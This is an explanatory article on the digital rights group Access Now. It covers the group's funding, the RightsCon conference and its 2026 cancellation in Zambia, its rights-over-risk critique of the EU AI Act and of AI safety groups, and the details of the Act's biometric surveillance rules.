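# Access Now and digital rights advocacy in AI governance

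## What Access Now is and how it works

Access Now is an international non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination as they apply to digital technology. It is headquartered in New York and hosts RightsCon, a global conference on human rights and technology. Its staff work on internet shutdowns, spyware, data protection, digital identity and AI. On AI, they ask governments for binding laws based on people's rights. They have pressed for this in the negotiations over the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI) and at the United Nations.

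Brett Solomon, Cameran Ashraf, Sina Rabbani and Kim Pham founded Access Now in July 2009, a month after Iran's disputed presidential election. Iranians were protesting against the result, and the founders passed on video footage from the country. They also gave activists technical advice from that first year, and this work became a formal Digital Security Helpline in 2013. Access Now is legally a Californian non-profit corporation with a sister association in Brussels, Access Now Europe. It also has branch offices in Costa Rica and Tunisia, though the board began to dissolve the Tunisian legal entity in August 2025, according to its *Combined Financial Statements* (2026).

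Solomon led the organisation for 15 years and stepped down on 19 July 2024. Joe Steele, the chief operating officer, filled in until 1 October, when Alejandro Mayoral Baños took over. Mayoral Baños, an activist and academic in Canada, had founded the Indigenous Friends Association. Access Now (2024) put its staff at over 140 people when it announced his appointment. In January 2026 Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist and long-serving board member, joined him as co-executive director. The board wanted to spread the workload and strengthen fundraising at a time of "narrowing funding pools" (Access Now, *Strengthening the foundation*, 2026).

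### The tools

In an undated brochure, Access Now divides its work into six programmes. The helpline gives 24-hour technical help to journalists, activists and civil society groups under digital attack. A grants programme funds grassroots organisations that work with the people most at risk. Policy staff advise lawmakers, lawyers intervene in court cases, campaigners organise petitions and public pressure, and the RightsCon conference brings these groups together in person.

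Some of these programmes support each other directly. The lawyers support helpline clients as well as filing amicus briefs, in which an outsider to a case advises the court. Helpline staff see attacks as they happen and share threat reports with partner groups. The campaign against internet shutdowns, #KeepItOn, is the most complete example of the cycle. Staff detect a suspected shutdown from remote measurements of internet traffic, then check it against news reports, local activists' accounts and statements from governments and network operators. They publish the confirmed cases as an annual data set, and a coalition of more than 180 organisations uses the evidence in lawsuits and UN advocacy. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, also uses the data in the scorecards that help it decide which countries receive money.

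The brochure lists no AI equivalent of the shutdown tracker. Its aims for AI are binding legal norms, responsible development and deployment, and more diversity among the people who design the systems. The AI work therefore relies on the policy staff, coalitions with other groups and the conference.

### Money and independence

Access Now had an income of $16.8 million in 2024 and $15.6 million in 2023. Government grants made up half of its income in 2024 and two-thirds in 2023. In 2024, staff cost $9.2 million, and the organisation gave $1.4 million in grants to other groups. It recorded a surplus of $1.0 million that year, after a deficit of $2.9 million in 2023, but the surplus came from grants that donors had tied to particular purposes or later years. The funds that management could spend freely fell by $1.2 million.

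The notes to the accounts list one government funder, the Swiss foreign ministry, which gave about $350,000 for work on shutdowns and elections and $317,000 for RightsCon in Costa Rica. Private foundations supply much of the rest. The Ford Foundation approved $450,000 for May 2024 to April 2026, partly for the international policy team, and the Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* grant provides $300,000 over 2025 and 2026. Grantable, a fundraising-software company, compiles US tax filings on its *Access Now* page, which ranks the Open Society Institute first among grantmakers, with $3.0 million between 2021 and 2024, and Luminate second, with $2.5 million. Those filings cover American grantmakers and leave out foreign governments, so they reveal little about who gives the most overall.

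Under its published rules, Access Now refuses money that could influence its priorities, policy positions or choice of regions, or damage its reputation. It lists each grant with its funder, date and amount. In *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*, the group insists on "total independence" from companies in its policy work and says that a significant portion of its corporate funding goes to RightsCon sponsorship and other events. It acknowledges policy disagreements with companies that fund it as well as with companies that do not.

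Access Now publicly challenges large companies. It belongs to Stop Silencing Palestine, a campaign that demanded a public audit of Facebook, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint. The risk of corporate influence is at its conference, where sponsors pay for a presence among the people who write criticism of them. But Access Now gets more money from governments, which provide half its income and write the AI laws it wants to change. Government funding is therefore at least as great a risk to its independence.

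### RightsCon

The conference began in October 2011 as the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference, with just over 400 people. For some years, Access Now alternated it between California and cities elsewhere, then varied the location more freely.

| Year | Place | Reported participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Silicon Valley | 400+ |
| 2012 | Rio de Janeiro | 400+ |
| 2014 | Silicon Valley | 700+ |
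| 2015 | Manila | 650+ |
| 2016 | Silicon Valley | 1,100+ |
| 2017 | Brussels | 1,500+ |
| 2018 | Toronto | 2,500+ |
| 2019 | Tunis | 2,750+ |
| 2020 | Online | 7,600+ |
| 2021 | Online | 9,200+ |
| 2022 | Online | 9,300+ |
| 2023 | San José, Costa Rica, and online | 8,300+ |
| 2025 | Taipei and online | 5,600+ |

Attendance jumped in 2020, when the pandemic moved the event online. Later totals combine in-person and online participants, so they are not directly comparable with those for Tunis or Toronto. Participants propose most of the sessions, and the organisers choose among the proposals. A full edition has more than 500 workshops, roundtables, talks and private meetings. Activists can meet officials and company staff they would struggle to reach from home, and groups that will later sign the same open letter get to know each other.

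Access Now's RightsCon conference sometimes produces a policy document. At the Toronto conference in May 2018, Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules). Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation were early endorsers. The declaration applies existing human rights law to machine learning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. It interprets that law as requiring governments to look for discriminatory effects before and during a system's use, tell the public where they use such systems, and keep opaque ones out of high-risk settings. Companies must identify likely discrimination, act to prevent it and publish what they found. People harmed by a system must have a route to a remedy. The declaration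 is not legally binding, but it gave campaigners an agreed position to present to officials who were writing laws.

### Lusaka, April 2026

A conference of this kind needs a host government that will let everyone in, and Access Now has had trouble with this more than once. In 2023 Costa Rica denied entry to over 300 would-be participants, most of them from the Global South, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In 2026 Access Now could not hold the conference at all.

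Access Now had chosen Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, for what would have been the first RightsCon in southern Africa, from 5 to 8 May. Its staff had been visiting since 2024 and had signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Technology and Science, which publicly welcomed the event in March. The following account of the last days of April relies largely on Access Now's own chronology in *A statement to our community about why RightsCon 2026 will not take place in Zambia* (2026).

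On 26 April the government endorsed the conference in a press release. On 27 April, the day the organisers landed in Lusaka, the technology ministry called them urgently to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese civil society groups planned to attend in person. Access Now objected and contacted its Taiwanese participants. Soon afterwards it heard that immigration officers were telling arriving delegates that the event had been cancelled.

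The next day, 28 April, a public holiday, a senior ministry official called to relay a message that RightsCon "would be cancelled or postponed". The official could not explain why, and asked for the programme and participant list, which the ministry already had. At 9:33 that evening, state-owned media announced a postponement. The government claimed the country needed more time, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* (2026).

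On 29 April the ministry invited the organisers to a meeting at 11:30, then delayed it and never held it. The organisers went anyway and delivered a letter by hand. They later received a formal reply by WhatsApp. Several sources also told Access Now informally that, for the postponement to be lifted, it would have to moderate certain topics and exclude communities at risk, including the Taiwanese, from both the in-person and online sessions. Access Now refused and told participants not to travel.

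Zambia's public reasons changed over time. The technology minister first cited pending "administrative and security clearances" for some speakers. The information ministry then asked for fuller disclosure of the event's themes to ensure that they matched Zambia's "national values". A month later Thabo Kawana, the ministry's top civil servant, admitted that "diplomatic sensitivities" had played a part but denied that there had been outside pressure, as Heard reported in *RightsCon* (2026), an article for the South African outlet Daily Maverick. The Chinese embassy in Lusaka did not immediately respond to Human Rights Watch, and by mid-May Beijing had not publicly acknowledged any role, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

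Access Now's evidence of Chinese pressure is a phone call from a ministry, which is second-hand testimony from a government with its own reasons to blame someone else. There is some support from other sources. A member of the Lusaka organising committee told Human Rights Watch that China had complained about the Taiwanese guests, though Human Rights Watch could not independently verify the complaint. Tech Policy Press noted that the Zambian site News Diggers had heard the same from unnamed sources. Lingua Sinica quoted Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, who complained that rights groups had blamed China without evidence.

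The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa goes further, calling the Chinese explanation an excuse. In Sishuwa's account, as reported by Heard, parliament was about to consider some 70 bills, several of them repressive, in the building next to the conference centre, with a general election due in August. Thousands of human rights activists next door would have been an embarrassment. But Zambia had hosted another digital rights forum in 2025, with government support and sessions on LGBT issues, according to Gbenga Sesan of the Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group. Sesan guesses that the earlier event posed no threat to China.

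The timing also suggests an external trigger. The government knew the parliamentary and electoral calendar when it endorsed the conference on 26 April, and something changed within a day or so. But domestic politics helps explain why it gave way so easily. Jane Munga and Steve Feldstein take roughly this view in *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia's Decision*, published by Just Security. Zambia owes China $5.7 billion and had just secured a $1.5 billion Chinese power investment, and a Chinese grant had paid for the conference centre. Munga and Feldstein treat pressure from Beijing as the main catalyst, and add that a government already arresting critics and restricting rallies had its own reasons to comply. *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, a policy brief of 25 November by the political scientist Hangwei Li (2026), examines how Chinese diplomatic pressure,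 domestic politics and a shrinking space for online dissent intersected before the election.

Even the size of the loss is uncertain. Access Now's May statement gave the more specific count of 3,700 participants, with 2,600 in person and 1,100 online. A July post by RightsCon (2026) gave a figure of more than 5,000.

Bridget Andere, a policy analyst at Access Now, described "a significant financial and opportunity loss" in Heard's *Censored in Lusaka* (2026). After 1,400 people answered a survey on what to do next, the organisers set up an online replacement, the RightsCon Continues Summit, for 22 and 23 September. The Internet Society and Sweden's aid agency, Sida, supported it. The summit was deliberately much smaller. RightsCon (2026) advertised 24 hours of programming and just over 50 sessions, a tenth of the Lusaka programme, with pay-what-you-can tickets. A host government cannot turn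 people away from an online summit, but much of what RightsCon offers happens between sessions and is harder to move online.

### Basic concepts

The **EU AI Act** sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated settings. "High-risk" uses, for example in hiring, credit, policing and border control, are legal, but the companies that build the systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use these systems also have some duties. A third tier carries only transparency duties, such as requiring a chatbot's provider to let people know they are talking to a machine. Other uses face few new obligations. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The Act takes a risk-based approach,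 in which duties grow with the estimated danger of a use. Access Now argues for a rights-based approach, which requires respect for people's rights however dangerous a use is estimated to be.

**Remote biometric identification** means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching faces or other bodily traits against a database. For example, a camera system in a railway station may compare every passer-by with a watchlist. The legal term is "real-time" identification if the comparison happens live, and "post" identification if police run the search later on recordings. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not remote identification, because the phone checks one willing person against one stored template. Campaigners use "biometric mass surveillance" for systems that track or sort people indiscriminately in public spaces.

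A **human rights impact assessment** is a study of how a system may affect people's rights. Assessors examine which groups the system will affect, which rights are at risk, and how severe and reversible the harm could be, ideally by talking to the people concerned. They do this before deployment and repeat it during use because both the system and its setting change. The assessment is effective only if a bad result can stop the project.

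**AI safety** is work to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, for example, or try to make them reliably follow their developers' intentions. An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people work on AI safety mainly to reduce existential risk, while others care more about nearer dangers such as cyberattacks.

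## The argument for rights over risk, and the criticism of AI safety

In 2020 the European Commission announced that it wanted a risk-based law on AI. Access Now set out its objection in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal.

A risk-based law relies on companies to estimate the danger of their own products. Access Now accepts this method for risks to a company's own operations, but not for risks to other people's privacy or freedom from discrimination. It considers rights "non-negotiable" and holds that nobody may weigh them against a company's interests, however small the risk.

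Companies that grade their own AI systems will also tend to understate the risk, because a low-risk label means fewer duties. Even an honest company can misjudge the risk, because AI systems behave unpredictably and ones that look trivial can do harm. Access Now gives the example of software that guesses a person's gender from their face. It systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, though many people consider it harmless. A system wrongly labelled low-risk would escape proper oversight.

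Access Now's last premise is that some uses of AI are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It counts remote biometric identification, automated gender "detection" and other forms of behavioural prediction among them. Better engineering doesn't help, since a more accurate camera system only tracks a crowd more effectively. Calling such a use "high-risk" suggests that testing and paperwork could make the risk tolerable.

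Access Now therefore wants governments to ban these uses outright. Every other system, in every sector, would need a human rights impact assessment, and whoever wants to build or use it would have to show that it does not violate rights. In October 2020, Access Now's site had published a post by Chander and Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. *Attention EU regulators* explains that the burden of proof should move because someone who skips a protest to avoid the city's live facial recognition has lost a freedom, but would struggle to prove or measure the loss. The post also calls for the assessments to be public and open to challenge.

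That openness matters because a company that understates risks will also understate its effects on rights. Access Now asks for independent experts and regulators to do the assessments, which would help, but the workload would be huge. Both a spelling checker and a system for detecting welfare fraud would need one. Fourteen EU governments, led by Denmark, worried about this kind of burden and wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now does leave some room for risk assessment, which it says could help to decide what should follow once a rights assessment is complete.

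### The comparison with data protection law

Access Now's model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law. It gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see it, and these rights apply even when the processing looks harmless. When industry groups called the GDPR a risk-based law, Access Now replied by citing the EU's data protection authorities, who had insisted during the negotiations that people keep their rights whatever the level of risk.

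Daniel Leufer, who works on AI at Access Now's Brussels office, and Fanny Hidvegi, who led the group's European policy work until 2024, developed the comparison into a law review article with Alessia Zornetta, a doctoral candidate at UCLA. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024) argues that the AI Act's move away from the GDPR's approach weakens its protection of human rights. The three also expect other countries to copy the Act, as they have copied earlier EU laws, so the weakness could spread.

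*The European Union's AI Settlement* (Gauci, 2025) explains that the GDPR and the AI Act differ in how easily a regulator can stop a project. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. If the risk is still high after precautions, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting. The AI Act's equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out for most high-risk uses, while other users of the system must do so for only two categories. Organisations file a summary of the assessment in an EU database, and no regulator has to approve the plan first.

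This supports Access Now's complaint about the AI Act, but it complicates the contrast between rights and risk, because the part of the GDPR closest to what Access Now wants takes effect only after someone has estimated that the risk is high.

### Can anyone weigh a right?

Access Now's claim that rights are non-negotiable is too strong as a description of the law. A few rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit most others if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. Gauci notes that data protection, the main right the GDPR protects, is not absolute. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a company's interests have some legal weight.

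A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this objection. Courts and legislatures may weigh rights, using published tests and giving reasons that others can challenge, but a company should not privately weigh them against its own profits. The case for bans also holds, though as a result of weighing. Chander and Jakubowska call indiscriminate biometric surveillance of public spaces inherently disproportionate, meaning that it would always fail the legal test. That is a claim about the harms and benefits of a particular use, and opponents can dispute it with evidence.

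In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, legal scholars at Emory University, reject the view that EU technology law is driven by rights, a view they associate above all with the legal scholar Anu Bradford. They compare EU and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation, and argue that the EU mainly aims to contain risk and keep a union of many states stable, using rights as tools for that purpose. They don't claim that the American approach is better, only that other countries should not copy the EU's just because it is framed in the language of rights.

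They support their thesis partly with a history of Europe's balance of power that begins with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which is only distantly related to rules about hiring software. Gauci makes a stronger case by applying the thesis to the text of the AI Act. The Act requires companies to reduce risks to a level they judge acceptable, follow technical standards and keep files for inspectors. Apart from the bans, no authority can stop a system on rights grounds alone if it otherwise complies. Gauci contrasts this with EU environmental law, which requires an assessment with public participation before a developer gets consent to build. Access Now wants something similar for AI, so its proposal has a working precedent.

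Mei and Sag think the GDPR is just as managerial as the AI Act. If they are right, Access Now has diagnosed the AI Act correctly but is wrong to treat the GDPR as a model. However, lawmakers' motives matter less to a person who uses the GDPR to get a copy of their file, because the right works whether the EU created it for the sake of human dignity or stability.

Other scholars disagree about how to improve the Act. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls it a realpolitik compromise and criticises its reliance on risk. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for ways to make it more genuinely risk-based. Access Now was pragmatic once the Act had been proposed. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi said that the risk-based approach "falls short of our original expectations" but that the draft contained very important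 safeguards.

### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Access Now's distrust of self-assessment came partly from experience. Hidvegi sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and contributed to its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now said at the time that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards behind them. The Partnership was also voluntary. Large technology companies had founded it in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and civil society groups.

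Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. Its letter to the leadership complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that Access Now had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. The members also disagreed too much to produce anything useful to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition. It preferred impact assessments and red lines to "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach" (a sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules).

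VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reports that Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that the organisation worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. The Partnership had also taken at least one firm position, against using algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial. But it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had agreed to anything that cost them money.

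### The 2024 case against AI safety groups

By 2024 Access Now saw a new rival for lawmakers' attention in groups that work on AI safety or existential risk and have ties to effective altruism. Its paper *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* lists these groups' growing influence as a threat to rights-based rules, along with others such as weak treaties and industry lobbying. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction.

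Access Now calls the movement "billionaire-backed" and says some organisations at its fringes have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies. Donors can affect which groups have the staff to attend policy meetings, but a group's funding is weak evidence about whether it is right. The charge also applies to Access Now. Its largest American grantmaker, the Open Society Institute, was founded by the billionaire George Soros, and Hidvegi left in April 2024 for an initiative of the Omidyar Group, which manages the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Links to racist and eugenicist philosophies are a good reason to avoid the organisations that have them, but they don't count against the rest of the movement.

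A more serious charge is that even moderate safety groups take a "radically utilitarian" approach that conflicts with human rights. Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on welfare. If a catastrophe could kill billions, even a tiny reduction in its probability might seem to justify mass surveillance of everyone who could cause it. Human rights law exists partly to block that kind of reasoning. But many people who are not utilitarians also want to prevent catastrophes, and governments have a duty under human rights law to protect life. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, violates nobody's rights. The conflict is with particular measures, such as surveillance, rather than with AI safety as a whole.

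Access Now also dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize", without saying exactly which ones. AI safety groups warn about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are already happening. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

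The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons.

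None of this shows that AI could cause human extinction, which would require far more than a wave of hacking or one dangerous pathogen. Access Now may turn out to be right that AI will never do so. But nobody has the evidence to say "never", and that claim is especially hard to defend if it also covers the nearer dangers.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The remaining charge is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then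 rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was and how much impact it would have.

The existential headlines raised people's concern about existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale of AI's capability in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly, by 0.18 points, in the first experiment. The one result in Access Now's favour came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

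Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are large and preregistered, so they are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias. But Access Now's complaint is also about "regulatory energy", and none of the participants was deciding how to spend a budget or draft a law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) instead questions whether the fear of extinction caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT's success may have produced both.

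### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some evidence about regulators, because its drafters had to decide which dangers companies must look for. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

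The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group on the same side as Access Now, thought the first draft had its priorities "backwards". CDT (2024) objected that the drafters had put speculative dangers ahead of harms that were already happening, and asked them to improve their risk assessment by weighing probability and severity more explicitly.

In the third draft, of March 2025, companies had to assess only four risks:

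- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over the model
- harmful manipulation

Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* explains that the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list, along with child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. They seem to have reasoned that systemic risks must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", and that risks to human rights mostly don't.

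Rights groups answered that the Act's own definition mentions fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Civil society participants in the drafting argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that risks to rights depend on how a company trains and fine-tunes a model, so the company that builds the model is well placed to reduce them. Legislators who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention".

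The final code of July 2025 kept the four named risks. It also tells companies to consider fundamental rights when they search for other systemic risks, but leaves them to judge whether they have found one. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the code as a significant step for fundamental rights but noted that it was voluntary.

Regulators gave the risks that AI safety groups emphasise a guaranteed place and most rights a conditional one, which supports Access Now's argument better than anything in the survey experiments. But the drafters did not have to choose between them, since a company can test a model for both hacking ability and bias. It is also unclear whether AI safety groups caused the outcome, because companies had their own reasons to want a short list and the drafters had a legal argument based on the AI Act's wording.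 The Act also deals with discrimination through its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Digital rights groups and AI safety advocates sometimes want similar limits on AI. In 2021, Access Now and 61 other organisations asked the European Commission for red lines on AI, with biometric mass surveillance as the most urgent. Five years later, Anthropic, an AI developer that emphasises safety, refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued in March 2026.

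The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, supported Anthropic on free-speech grounds. On 13 March, Access Now joined the Abolitionist Law Center, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Tech Justice Law in an amicus brief "in support of neither party". Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) summarises the brief, in which the four groups argued that Anthropic's limits were too weak. Its surveillance limit did not protect non-citizens, and its weapons limit still allowed the military to use Claude to recommend targets in Iran, as long as a person approved each strike. The groups said that such use was already contributing to war crimes, and that both company officers and officials could face prosecution.

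Access Now and its partners, now joined by the Dutch research group SOMO, filed a fuller version, Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), on 24 June. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. AI systems can turn huge amounts of surveillance data into a target within seconds. The groups argue that officers lose most of the time saved if they check each target properly, and break the law if they don't. They also cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations they could have verified themselves.

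This is a strong argument against hurried approval, and it relies on concerns AI safety researchers share, such as unreliable models and human supervisors who trust them too much. The evidence that Claude caused particular deaths is weaker. The brief cites the bombing of an Iranian girls' school, which killed 175 people, but press reports attribute that strike to outdated targeting data, which could also have misled human analysts. The groups say only that the wider civilian toll "may reflect" Claude's errors.

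On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She had already said that the lawsuit was not about the policy question of AI's role in war, and her ruling left open whether the military may lawfully select targets with AI at this speed.

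## The campaign on the EU AI Act and biometric surveillance

The campaign started before the Commission had published a draft of the AI Act. In early 2021 Access Now and 61 other organisations asked for red lines. Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition against biometric mass surveillance, was then collecting signatures for a ban through a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if it reaches a million signatures. The petition had over 70,000 by May 2022, according to ARTICLE 19 (2022), a free-expression group in the coalition. Organisations were easier to recruit, and over 200 signed a call for a worldwide ban that Access Now hosted.

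The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with broad exceptions. On 30 November, 114 organisations responded with a joint statement, which Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). Access Now and nine other groups drafted it. The signatories accepted that the Act would have tiers of risk and tried to change what went into them. They wanted more bans, a fundamental rights impact assessment before anyone used a high-risk system, a public record of each use, and a right to an explanation and a remedy. Hidvegi said Access Now's priority was a law that protected people's rights effectively, rather than an AI law as such.

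Two narrower appeals followed. On 10 May 2022, Access Now and 52 other organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament as part of the Reclaim Your Face campaign, asking them to extend the ban to companies, apply it to recorded footage and delete the exceptions. In December, Access Now organised a statement on migrants with EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a network that works with undocumented migrants. Another 163 organisations and 29 individuals supported it, according to Access Now's *EU AI Act Must Protect All People, Regardless Of Migration Status*. Access Now also co-leads #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that works on surveillance of migrants.

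The table compares the coalition's demands with three versions of the law.

| Use of AI | Coalition's demand | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Full ban | Ban for police, with exceptions | Full ban | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Full ban | High-risk | Ban, except for police investigating serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with extra rules for police |
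| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border agencies | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Full ban | High-risk | Ban on predictions about people and places | Ban on predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
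| Migration | Ban on profiling that restricts asylum and on forecasts that help to stop border crossings | High-risk, with an exemption for large EU databases | More uses classed as high-risk, but neither ban | Neither ban; large EU databases have until 2030 |

The campaigners came closest to their goal in June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position. Access Now called that text "very strong", though Parliament had already rejected the campaigners' main demands on migration. Talks with national governments, which ended in a deal that December, narrowed most of the other bans.

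### Article 5 in practice

Article 5 of the final Act bans the police from live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It then lets each national government permit this for up to three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
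- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A government that passes no law allowing police use keeps the full ban. Others can pass a law that allows fewer purposes or removes crimes from the list.

Suppose that police want to use live facial recognition to look for a murder suspect in a city square. Their country must already have a law that allows live scans for murder suspects. The police force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must then approve the scan and limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency, police may register the system late and start scanning before they have approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and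 delete the data. The system compares every passer-by with the suspect's photograph, but police may use it only to confirm the suspect's identity. A match alone cannot justify a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

The suspect gets away, and the next day police search recorded footage of the square for the same face. This search falls under Article 26, which is looser. It doesn't limit searches to listed crimes, so police could run one in a shoplifting case. They need approval within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a possible suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not search recordings without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

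The rules for recordings have not taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 26, to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already use a system by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. Meanwhile, the EU's data protection rules for police still apply to searches of recordings.

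Suppose a border agency points the same live cameras at the queue at a border crossing. The Act's definition of a public space leaves out border control areas, so Article 5 doesn't ban the scan or require a special national law or a link to a serious crime. If the agency later searches its recordings to enforce immigration rules, Article 26's approval rule also seems not to apply, because it covers criminal investigations. The system is still high-risk, so the agency will eventually have to meet the general duties for such systems, but it will register the system in a non-public part of the database. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) points out that people will not learn that an authority uses such a system.

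### The argument over the exceptions

In the Act's introductory text, lawmakers defend the exceptions on the grounds that a substantial public interest outweighs the risks in a few narrowly defined situations. This argument is most persuasive when a child has just been kidnapped, because police have little time and cameras can check far more faces than officers can.

Campaigners reply that police cannot look for one face in a crowd without scanning all the others. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide to which Access Now's staff contributed, cites the Italian data protection authority's view that such scans in public spaces can never be targeted. EDRi also argues that a permanent network of cameras with facial recognition remains after a specific threat has ended. Austria's government, a party to the negotiations, made a similar complaint, calling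 the exceptions "too far-reaching".

EDRi adds that live facial recognition in London trials was right only about 19% of the time. Those trials took place before 2020, so they are weak evidence about current systems, and better accuracy would not satisfy the campaigners anyway. Their stronger argument is that a narrow permission can grow, because a city has to install the cameras before a child goes missing and can then easily put them to further uses. Whether the Act prevents this depends on the judges and authorities who approve the scans.

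### A failure for human rights?

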